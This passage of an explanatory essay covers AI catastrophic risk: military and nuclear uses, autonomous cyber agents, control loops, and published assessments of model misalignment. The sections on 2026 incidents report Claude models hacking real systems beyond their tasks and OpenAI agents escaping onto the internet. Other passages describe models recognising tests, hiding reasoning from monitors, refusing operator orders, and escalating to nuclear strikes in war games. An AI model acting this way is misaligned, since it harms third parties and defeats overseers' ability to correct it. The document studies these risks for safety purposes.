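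Researchers also cannot infer from experiments on individuals what would happen if someone controlled the information of a whole country, because each participant goes back to friends, newspapers and websites that the experiment has not changed. Under nationwide control, those sources would change too. The effect might be much larger, because nobody would be left to contradict the official story, or smaller, because people who know that the government controls every source often learn to distrust them all. Researchers cannot randomly assign whole countries to censorship, so they are unlikely to settle this with an experiment.

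A regime may not need to change anyone's mind to prevent protests. People who hate the government will still stay at home if they expect the police to identify them or think nobody else will turn up, much as soldiers stand aside in a coup that seems to have already succeeded. Surveillance and censorship can keep people isolated in this way. The Chinese evidence on protests is therefore more worrying than the evidence on persuasion, even though it covers only local unrest in one already authoritarian country.

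Censorship could also harm the regime that imposes it. If nobody dares to report a new disease or a faulty weapon, the government may learn of it too late. Surveillance might recover some of this information by picking up what people say in private, but only if they still feel safe enough to say it.

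## Military use of AI

Armed forces already have weapons that could kill a tenth of humanity, so AI could contribute to a catastrophe just by making a war more likely to start or spread, or by replacing someone who would have stopped it.

In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) survey how military AI could contribute to a global catastrophe. They count any event that kills at least a million people across several regions, a much lower threshold than a tenth of humanity. Even so, they think autonomous weapons are unlikely to reach it on their own in the near future, and they worry more about the effect of AI on nuclear weapons. They expect most military AI to do routine work for some years, such as planning supplies and predicting when vehicles will need repair.

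### Nuclear decisions

A leader deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons depends on other people. Radar operators and analysts interpret the signs of an attack, officers summarise them and present options, and crews carry out the order. AI could do part of this work at almost any stage. For example, it might use satellite data and intelligence reports to estimate whether an attack has begun and to list possible responses. If it wrongly indicates an attack and nobody questions the estimate in time, the leader could order a launch in response to an attack that isn't happening.

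In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. For AI advice to cause a nuclear war, the people in Petrov's position would have to trust the system too much or have too little time to question it.

Maas and colleagues describe six ways in which AI could make nuclear escalation more likely:

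1. A government could let AI authorise a launch, or choose the targets after a launch order without human review.
2. AI could speed up a conflict and leave leaders less time to think. Leaders might rush even if they only believed that the enemy had faster AI.
3. AI could fail in systems that nuclear forces depend on, such as the power grid or the computers that deliver intelligence.
4. AI-generated disinformation could mislead leaders, and a third party could use it to push two enemies into war.
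5. AI could help hackers attack nuclear command systems. An attack on ordinary military computers could also look like an attack on the nuclear forces that share them.
6. AI could make a first strike more attractive, for instance by helping naval drones to track the submarines that a country relies on for retaliation. States racing for such advantages might also adopt unsafe systems.

Only the first of these gives AI any authority over nuclear weapons. The submarine example differs from the others because it doesn't require AI to make a mistake. If AI became very good at finding submarines, each side would have more reason to fear a first strike and to launch one before it lost the chance. All six scenarios are hypothetical, and Maas and colleagues do not estimate how likely they are.

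In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) take such statements as a sign that nuclear-armed states generally prefer not to give AI the authority to launch these weapons.

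These promises are valuable, but no inspector checks whether governments keep them, and a later government could abandon them. The Soviet Union found automation attractive enough to build Perimeter, a system that could launch its missiles semi-automatically if sensors detected a nuclear attack and contact with the Kremlin was lost. Perimeter still included a few human operators. The promises also don't specify how much human involvement is enough, so a president with ten minutes to decide and only an AI-written summary to read would still formally be in control.

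### Payne's war games

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, tested how language models behave when they play the leaders themselves. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself.

The players led two fictional superpowers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended move and then chose its actual one. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. Once a player was making nuclear moves, there was a 5% to 15% chance per turn that an accident would make its action more extreme than it had chosen. Only that player knew it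 was an accident.

No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved making a concession. Nuclear moves, which included threats, led the opponent to de-escalate only 25% of the time. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times an accident escalated a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely reached the level of battlefield nuclear weapons, and it lost all four games against other models. In games with a deadline, it reached that level every time and won six out of eight. Payne points out that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the time limit may not explain the whole difference.

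Reports of the study disagree about how often the models used nuclear weapons. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* reported that they did so in 95% of the games (20 of 21). King's College London's headline, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), mentions only signalling, but the same page quotes Payne as saying that tactical nuclear use occurred in 95% of games. Payne's paper reports that both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of games, and that at least one side reached the level it calls tactical use in 95%.

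But this second figure counts every move at or above a limited nuclear strike on the paper's scale, and two of the higher moves are only threats to destroy cities. A game would therefore count as nuclear use even if a player only made such a threat and nobody fired anything. Some players also reached this level by accident. So although 20 games reached this level, a model may not have deliberately fired a nuclear weapon in all of them. The number of games in which one did may not be much lower, since Payne mentions only three cases in which a player threatened a strategic strike without the full consequences of nuclear war. The only game that stayed below this level, GPT-5.2 against itself, lasted 40 turns without a nuclear strike.

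The rules probably encouraged much of this aggression. The player who made the more aggressive move generally gained territory, and territory decided the winner. In one scenario, the players were told that survival required "decisive nuclear action". No real lives or cities were at stake. The study had no human players, so it cannot show whether people would have been more careful under the same rules. However, Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne also warns that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. Newer models have since replaced all three that he tested.

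The games are better evidence that a model's caution in one setting may not carry over to another. Someone who tested GPT-5.2 only in games without deadlines would have thought it almost too peaceful. A military that wants advice from a model should therefore test it under many kinds of pressure, including deadlines.

Payne told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but added that models already advise human strategists. His experiment had no human strategist who could reject the advice. To measure the danger he describes, researchers would have to present officials with the same crisis with and without AI advice and compare their decisions.

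### Better warning and verification

AI might also prevent wars. Petrov had to judge a single alarming report in a few minutes. A system that compared satellite, radar and other data at once could have shown him that no other data supported the report. If AI could rule out false alarms sooner, leaders would have more time to decide about the remaining alarms. It could also help them notice an enemy's preparations early enough to negotiate.

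AI could also help verify arms control treaties. Countries are more willing to limit their weapons if they can check that others are doing the same, and AI can search far more satellite images than human analysts can. It could look for new missile silos or unusual activity at a weapons factory, leaving inspectors to investigate the suspicious cases. Payne also suggests using AI simulations to study how stable deterrence is and how well alliance commitments would hold up under stress.

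The case for using AI in verification is strongest for large, fixed installations such as missile silos, and knowing where these are has long been part of arms control. Mobile launchers and submarines protect their owner because the enemy cannot find them, so AI that made them easy to find could help verify a treaty but also make a first strike more tempting. For early warning, developers would have to train and test an AI system mostly on simulated attacks, because nobody has ever recorded a large nuclear attack. The system might be excellent at recognising the false alarms of the past and still fail on a new kind.

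Whether AI makes nuclear war more or less likely depends a lot on how governments use it. Software that gives an officer a second opinion and helps them question an alarm makes war less likely. The same software could make war more likely if a government used it to replace the officer or to shorten the time for a decision.

### Autonomous weapons in very large numbers

An autonomous weapon finds and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Its operator gives it a description of the target and an area to search. Navies have used automatic guns against incoming missiles for years, and a 2017 survey that Maas and colleagues cite found 49 deployed systems able to attack targets without a human operator. In 2021 a UN report suggested that a Turkish drone had attacked fleeing soldiers in Libya on its own.

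Somebody could release a huge swarm of small autonomous drones against a population. Soldiers can refuse an order to massacre civilians, but drones would not. Soldiers can also notice that a supposed enemy position is a school, whereas one wrong order or one error in the target description could affect every drone in a swarm at once. The remaining human checks would be the people who approve the attack and anyone able to call the drones back.

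Maas and colleagues found several practical barriers to killing on a global scale in this way:

- Small drones have little power, range or room for explosives, while drones that can carry a deadly weapon over a useful distance are harder to build in huge numbers.
- Somebody has to transport the drones to their targets.
- States that want to kill large numbers of people already have nuclear weapons, which are more destructive and may be no more expensive.
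- Terrorists would struggle to prepare such a large attack without anyone noticing.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre has estimated that drones could inflict 100,000 casualties for $40 million. This assumes that each drone costs $100, that half of them fail, and that delivery doubles the cost. Killing a million people at that rate would take two million drones, and the world bought about five million consumer drones in 2020. Killing a tenth of humanity would take 1.6 billion drones and $320 billion. A rich state could afford this, but making the drones would take more than 300 years at the 2020 rate of production, and getting them to people all over the world would be even harder.

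Some of the evidence for these barriers is old. Maas and colleagues cite a 2019 forecast that the world would buy only about 2,000 attack drones over the next decade. The war in Ukraine soon made that forecast obsolete, because both sides have used cheap attack drones in far larger numbers. People still steer many of these drones, but the war showed that a motivated state can expand production quickly. Killing a million people looks more feasible than in 2023, though killing a tenth of humanity remains very far off.

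The chapter also mentions ways to do more damage with fewer drones. They could attack nuclear power plants or spread a chemical or biological weapon, in which case the number of deaths would depend mostly on the weapon. A government could also use drones to murder part of its own population over several years, which would avoid the problem of reaching the whole world at once. Maas and colleagues say this possibility needs more research.

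### AI agents that attack infrastructure

Dubber and Lazar think researchers have paid too much attention to killer robots and too little to autonomous agents that attack computer networks. A robot eventually runs out of fuel or ammunition, but software can copy itself.

In one example, a government tells an AI agent to disrupt another country's elections. The agent finds the electoral commission's computers, looks for a weakness, writes a program to exploit it and hides inside the network. It learns from stolen documents that the commission prints its voter lists a week before the vote, so it wipes the lists and their backups eight days before the vote. The government chose the goal, but nobody approved the individual steps.

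When Dubber and Lazar wrote in 2025, there was no public evidence that anyone had used a fully autonomous agent of this kind. AI tools could already help with each stage of an attack but could not reliably plan and run the whole operation. AI is now much closer to being able to do this, although finishing a long software task is easier than sustaining an attack for months against people trying to stop it.

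Dubber and Lazar expect states to aim military AI agents at electricity, fuel and water supplies, because threatening these gives a government power over its enemies. A small country might also want an agent that would retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed its government. States might then hurry to deploy agents before testing them properly.

A catastrophe could happen only if the operators could no longer stop the agent. A single copy on one computer is easy to switch off, but an agent that had spread copies or pieces of itself across many countries could replace any that defenders removed. Dubber and Lazar warn that defenders might never be certain they had found them all.

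They consider three objections:

- **Such agents would be too fragile.** Dubber and Lazar reply that computer networks use standard formats, which software can read more easily than a battlefield. Two simple worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused more than $14 billion of damage in 2017 without any ability to adapt.
- **Large AI models would attract attention when they copied themselves.** Thieves have moved hundreds of gigabytes out of company networks without anyone noticing in time, and an agent could place its largest parts only on powerful computers that nobody was watching.
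- **Governments could ban them.** A ban would be hard to verify because a state that revealed its methods of attack would make them useless. Criminals would also ignore it.

The replies show that such an agent could be a serious problem, but not that it would kill people on a global scale. Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that running a large model in pieces across distant computers is slow, although they expect engineers to overcome this within a few years. Their definition of a catastrophe includes events as small as the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, and they do not estimate how many people an agent might kill. To kill a tenth of humanity, an agent would have to cut off power or water in many countries for a long time.

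It is also unclear whether Dubber and Lazar are right that states will inevitably build agents they cannot control. An agent that spreads around the world could damage the country that released it, so most governments have a strong reason to insist on an off switch. That reason is weaker for an automatic retaliation system, which is meant to work when nobody is left to give orders.

The best defences would be useful even if nobody ever built such an agent. Operators can separate the network that controls a water plant from the one that controls the power grid, so that a break-in at one does not spread to the other. They can also keep manual controls and paper records and practise using them. Security experts have recommended much of this for years, but the cost has kept many operators from doing it.

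### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A company that supplies AI to an army can try to limit by contract how the AI is used. In early 2026 this led to a public conflict between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that Anthropic demanded assurances that the government would not use its AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or deploy autonomous weapons. The government rejected any restrictions, citing national security. Axios traces the standoff to the military's use of Claude in a January raid against Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela.

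On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk. Mortlock, Mosman and Levine note in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (2026) that neither order cited a legal authority. The Pentagon then issued two designations under different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts.

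Courts have so far ruled differently on two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. A California judge blocked one in March, and in August the court found that it violated the company's right to free speech, according to Mealey's *Anthropic Largely Prevails In Suit Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the other while the case continued, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had excluded Claude from its supply chain after Anthropic refused to relax the contractual prohibitions on the model's use.

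That ruling still stood in mid-November. Anthropic has asked the full court to reconsider it and warns that it exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

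A government has good reason to be careful about its AI suppliers, because an army that relies on a model needs to know that the company cannot secretly change the model's behavior. The secret-loyalty scenarios raise the same concern. There is also a good argument that elected officials, rather than company executives, should decide how a country defends itself. But neither point is a reason to free the government from limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons, and a supplier may know better than its customer when a model is too unreliable for a task.

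The dispute also shows that one company's refusal can achieve little. Axios reports that Elon Musk's company xAI agreed to let the military use its model, Grok, in classified systems. Congress could set limits on the Pentagon that applied whichever model it bought and did not depend on a company's willingness to lose business.

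## Weak control of AI systems

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about who should decide how a model is used. Any such decision matters only if people can make the model follow it. Control here means keeping an AI system's behaviour within chosen limits and being able to restore those limits when something goes wrong.

An electricity company might use an AI agent to schedule maintenance on its power lines. The agent should aim for what the company intended, a reliable supply. The company tests the agent before relying on it, perhaps on the faults and weather of past years. It limits the agent's access so that the agent can propose a schedule but cannot disconnect a line. Engineers monitor the agent's schedules while it is in use. They also need to be able to stop it, which requires an off switch and someone who can write the next day's schedule by hand.

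Safeguards such as testing, limited access and monitoring can make up for one another's failures. If an AI agent's aims are slightly wrong, a test may reveal it, and if the test misses it, limited access may keep the damage small. But this works only if the safeguards don't all fail for the same reason. For example, a company in a hurry may shorten the tests, widen access and cut monitoring at the same time.

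### A control loop and the ways it fails

Engineers in safety-critical industries use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method based on the work of the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, to find out how control could fail. They look for ways a system could leave its safe limits, which can happen even when every part works as its designers intended. Older methods are mostly used to find parts that might break. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies STPA to AI.

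The method describes control as a loop. In the maintenance example, the control-room engineers are the controller. They act through an actuator, the screen where they approve a schedule, change the agent's instructions or switch the agent off. The agent, the repair crews and the grid make up the controlled process. Sensors, such as meters and the agent's own reports, carry information back to the engineers. The engineers decide what to do using rules and a mental picture of how the process works, and either can be wrong.

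Suppose a city needs 900 megawatts and gets it through four lines that can carry 500 each, so any two are enough. The power company allows only one line out for repair at a time, so that the supply would survive the failure of another. In STPA's terms, the loss to avoid is a blackout, and the hazard is having two lines out for repair at once. The city would still have power in that state, but if a third line failed, the last one would have to carry all 900 megawatts and would cut out, causing a blackout.

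STPA then asks how the engineers' own actions, or their failure to act, could create the hazard or turn it into a blackout:

| What goes wrong | Example on the grid |
|---|---|
| A needed action is missing | The agent schedules two repairs for the same afternoon, and nobody rejects the second |
| An action is itself dangerous | Engineers switch the agent off in a storm, when nobody else has an up-to-date list of the lines that are out |
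| An action comes at the wrong time | Engineers reject the second repair after the crew has disconnected the line |
| An action ends too soon or too late | After a near miss, engineers check every schedule by hand but stop after three quiet months, or they continue for so long that repairs fall behind and old lines fail |

A correct order can also fail because it never arrives or the agent ignores it. Barrett and colleagues expect timing and duration to be especially difficult, since an AI system may act much faster than the people supervising it.

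The last step is to ask why each failure might happen. Suppose the company trained the agent by rewarding it for finishing repairs on schedule, and in every test this went together with a reliable supply. Nobody wrote the one-line rule into the agent's instructions, because the human scheduler it replaced had always known it. One week there are more crews than usual, and the agent schedules two repairs at once. The engineers' screen correctly shows a steady supply and a record number of repairs. The city is now one fault away from a blackout, even though the crews do good work, the meters are accurate and the reject button works.

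Other causes lie more with organisations than with the agent. Barrett and colleagues point out that regulators may have written no rules for such a system, or rules too vague to apply. Engineers may overestimate the agent and use it for work beyond its abilities. They may also know it should go offline but leave it running because the company has come to depend on it. If luck prevents accidents for a year, managers may wrongly conclude that a safeguard was unnecessary.

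In a more awkward case from the paper, an AI system that understands a power grid better than its engineers might refuse an order because obeying would cause a blackout. The refusal would prevent harm, but the engineers would then have a system that obeys only when it agrees with them, and they might be unable to tell whether its next refusal was also justified.

Leveson found that control often weakens well before it fails. Organisations become complacent, their understanding of the system goes out of date, and several weaknesses build up until one event exposes them together. Companies then tend to fix the immediate cause of the event and leave the other weaknesses. After a blackout, the electricity company would do better to find out what else the old scheduler knew that nobody wrote down than to just forbid the agent to schedule those two repairs together. Regular audits can find such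 gaps, and so can a safety review whenever the company installs a new version of the model.

Barrett and colleagues studied only a simple control loop, with human controllers and a system already in use. They left out interacting groups of agents and AI that modifies itself, and they do not claim that STPA finds every hazard or is better than other methods. Nobody knows whether STPA would work for AI far more capable than people. They suggest it could still be useful for such systems, because if designers cannot describe any loop that would control a system, they have a good reason not to build it.

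### From a failure to a loss of control

Having two lines out on one afternoon is a failure of control, but the engineers can reconnect a line and correct the agent. A loss of control is worse because people no longer have the means to correct the AI. The International AI Safety Report, in a definition that Barrett and colleagues quote, uses the term only for AI that operates outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

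The same report distinguishes an active form, in which an AI system undermines people's control, from a passive form, in which people stop exercising it. The passive form requires very little from the AI. If the electricity company lays off its human schedulers, then after some years nobody may be able to write a safe schedule by hand. The off switch still works, but the engineers don't press it because doing so would risk the blackout they want to prevent.

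The active form requires an AI system to keep operating while people try to stop it. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, looked for signs of this early in 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against efforts to detect and stop it.

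That conclusion agrees with the International AI Safety Report 2026, which judged that current systems could not cause a loss of control. In METR's terms, starting a rogue deployment would be a failure of control, and would become a loss of control only if people could not shut it down. But METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and both assessments predate today's strongest models.

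### Whether training produces the intended aims

Developers cannot write aims directly into a model. They train it with examples and rewards, check how it behaves, and hope that the good behaviour carries over to situations the training did not include.

In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about how Claude should act and why also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems that behave well. Training models directly on cases similar to the test improved their scores on it, but not their results in separate audits.

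*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written in December by a member of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, is less encouraging. It says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, in which one kind of training failed to generalize. Teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour looks more promising than training it on examples, but the evidence comes from a few tests on models that newer ones have replaced.

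If a developer can train a model to score better on a test without changing how it behaves elsewhere, a high score is weak evidence that the model has good aims. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises this problem with the alignment scores that companies publish, since outsiders can hardly tell whether training taught the models only to do well on those tests.

In November 2025, the Anthropic researcher evhub considered most existing models "pretty well aligned" but was very worried about future ones (*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*). Some of those models have since been released, and their record is mixed.

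### The incidents of 2026

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Claude models got into other organisations' real computer systems during hacking tests built by an outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a batch of transcripts, and Anthropic did not discover the fourth incident, which happened in January, until it was collecting transcripts for METR in August. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. The monitoring worked in the end, but for months nobody at Anthropic knew that one of its models had broken into a real system. Engineers can stop an agent only after they notice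 what it is doing, so slow monitoring also weakens their ability to stop it.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and set it a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and did things that affected real people and organisations. This behaviour is harder to excuse than that of a model that attacks real computers because its instructions call them a simulation.

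In all these tests, the models ran without the safeguards that normally restrict hacking by Anthropic's public models. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often the public models misbehave, but better evidence of what a model will do when its training is the main restraint on it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems, which it calls motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The power-grid agent has the second problem in a mild form.

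OpenAI also had trouble controlling its agents. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, write that agents began breaking loose inside the company in May, soon reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. They add that OpenAI did not begin to explain this publicly until the end of July, and that its first account understated the problem. They oppose building superintelligence and have an interest in telling the story dramatically, but the companies' own behaviour suggests that the trouble was serious. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained by rewarding what it does, to improve safety.

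### What outside reviewers concluded

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". However, it suspected that the model could sometimes recognise a test, which would make the results less reliable, and it knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. METR said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

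The incident that Anthropic discovered in August involved an early version of this model. It shows that a serious incident can stay hidden for longer than the few weeks METR found reassuring, but it does not refute METR's reasoning, because it happened in a test and not in public use.

Anthropic's next assessment, its *Risk Report* (2026), covered its models up to July. Its case about misalignment rests on several claims, including that the models probably lack strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone undetected, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the remaining harm. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, such as models having stronger hidden capabilities or recognising tests more often than it believes.

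In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

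This verdict is much less reassuring than "low risk" sounds. If a power company's agent is harmless because it can only read the schedule, the company has reason to worry when it gives the agent more access. An AI developer in the same position has reason to worry about each new model. The reviewers' agreement is therefore weak evidence about the risk from models that Anthropic has released since July, and no evidence about future ones.

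The review was fairly light because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing and the conclusions did not change. With more access, the reviewers might have found further problems or better reasons for confidence.

In November METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the same report's section on AI that automates AI research. METR again agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A company will find it hard to tighten its safeguards in time if it cannot say whether it has crossed its own threshold.

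Monitoring models' written reasoning may also be getting harder. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check it for signs of trouble, often using other models. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In response, Lindsey's team is concentrating on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly. If those methods mature quickly, they could more than make up for the loss, but until then developers depend on written reasoning that is becoming less complete.

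### Disobedient systems and obedient ones

In the incidents of 2026, AI systems did things their developers did not want, but weak control can also mean that a system does what the wrong person wants. Suppose a resentful engineer with a valid login orders the maintenance agent to take three of the four lines out of service on a winter night, and the agent obeys. The control loop between the engineer and the agent works, but the loop through which the company controls its staff has failed. Barrett and colleagues leave malicious people out of their analysis, so their list of causes would not include this danger.

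To prevent misalignment, developers need training that carries over to new situations, tests that reveal how a model behaves when it isn't being tested, and monitoring of what agents do on their own initiative. Preventing misuse requires them to know who their users are, refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious patterns among customers, and protect the model's weights from theft. Perfect obedience would fix misalignment but, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argued, could make misuse worse.

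Limits on access help guard against both misaligned AI systems and people who intend harm. If disconnecting a second line requires two people's approval, neither a misaligned agent nor one resentful engineer can do it alone. Being able to stop a system also helps in both cases. A company can cut off a customer's access to a model it hosts, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

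Safeguards against misaligned models differ from safeguards against misuse, so evidence that one kind works does not show that the other does. METR's October review concerned misaligned models and did not assess how well Anthropic prevents terrorists from using its models. In a statement reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company has seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. This suggests that the danger is real and that the filters catch some attempts, but Anthropic can count only the attempts it notices.

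### How rivalry weakens control

Control takes time and money, and a company that spends more on it than its competitors may fall behind. Suppose two companies could each spend three extra months testing a new model. Each might be willing to do so if the other does, but not alone. Reliable information about what the other is doing might then be enough to let both slow down. If each would rather release early even when the other waits, information is not enough, and somebody has to enforce the delay.

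Safeguards against misuse are under the same commercial pressure. A filter strict enough to stop a would-be poisoner will also block some requests from chemists and doctors, who can switch to a company with a less strict filter. Amodei lists Anthropic's strict biological safeguards among the measures that hurt it commercially.

Anthropic's record shows the effects of competitive pressure, although people disagree about how large they are. In a list of complaints that Mowshowitz reproduces, Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, objects that its revised safety policy dropped the commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Calvin also quotes an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei concedes that the company handled some of these matters badly, but defends the new policy as necessary for flexibility. He argues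 that Anthropic can start a "race to the top", in which a leading company raises the standard for everyone by showing that responsible development is possible, and he points to costly decisions such as delaying the release of Mythos.

Those decisions and the slowdowns in training after the summer's incidents are evidence that rivalry does not override everything else. But by Amodei's own account, his strategy works much better if Anthropic stays at the frontier. To stay there, the company has to keep up with its fastest rival, even one that spends less on safety, and this makes it hard to keep a promise to stop unilaterally.

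Rivalry between developers also limits what outsiders can check. METR saw a great deal of confidential material for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable aim, since speeding up competitors could itself increase the danger, but the redactions mean that everyone else must take METR's conclusions largely on trust.

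METR needs companies' permission to inspect them, so it has less power than an inspector with a legal right of access. In its assessment of four companies in early 2026, it let any of them withdraw silently before approving the release of confidential information. METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement about which redactions to resist, and that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, but it stands by its conclusions.

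The problem is harder between countries because no authority governs them all. Barrett and colleagues note that governments may disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and that a country may relax its safeguards to gain an advantage over those that keep them. A government that thinks a rival is a few months behind may regard a six-month pause for testing as giving up its lead. It may also want the strongest models for its own armed forces, which gives it a reason to hurry the companies it is supposed to regulate.

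Cotra concludes that companies should keep slowing down on their own when they need to, but that a lasting reduction in risk will probably require shared technical standards, enforced across the industry and internationally. Nobody yet has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, so Cotra first wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of their evidence. Competitors could then copy safety methods that work, and independent scientists could judge the results. Publishing would also help show which rivals are really taking precautions, but companies would have to release some details they now redact to protect their lead.

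## Catastrophes that need several conditions at once

Most of the conditions for a catastrophe are dangerous only in combination with others. For example, an AI system with weak controls does little harm if its aims are good, or if it has no access to anything important. Safety engineers use fault trees to work out which combinations are dangerous.

A fault tree has the disaster at the top and its possible causes below, joined by gates. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) explains that an AND gate produces its output only if all its inputs occur, while an OR gate needs just one. To draw a tree, an engineer asks what could directly cause the disaster, asks the same about each answer, and stops at events simple enough to check. Mackie's formula for the house fire can be drawn as a fault tree.

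American missile programmes made fault tree analysis popular in the 1960s. According to *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), an early calculation gave the Apollo moon landings such a low chance of success that NASA mostly stopped calculating risks until after the Challenger accident in 1986. The handbook also warns that several common, nearly harmless events can cause a disaster when they happen together, and that such combinations are often more dangerous than a single rare fault.

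### A small tree with three routes

The tree below has an OR gate at the top and an AND gate under each route:

- **AI contributes to a global catastrophe or to permanent disempowerment** if any one of these happens:
  - **Lasting worldwide tyranny**, which needs exclusive access to the strongest AI AND automated force AND control over information
  - **Nuclear war**, which needs AI in nuclear decisions AND an international crisis AND a human check that fails
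  - **AI takeover**, which needs a misaligned AI AND access to the world AND weak control

Engineers call a set of conditions a "minimal cut set" if it is enough to cause the disaster but would not be if any condition were removed. This tree has three, one for each route. The three conditions for tyranny plus a crisis would also produce tyranny, but that set isn't minimal because the crisis can be removed. Of the 512 possible combinations of the nine conditions, 169 lead to the disaster, and each contains at least one of the three minimal sets.

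No condition appears in all three sets, so none is necessary for a catastrophe in general. Even if nobody had exclusive access to AI, there could still be a nuclear war or a takeover. The number of conditions present is also a poor measure of danger, because six of the nine could be present without a catastrophe if each set lacked one, while three are enough if they all belong to the same set.

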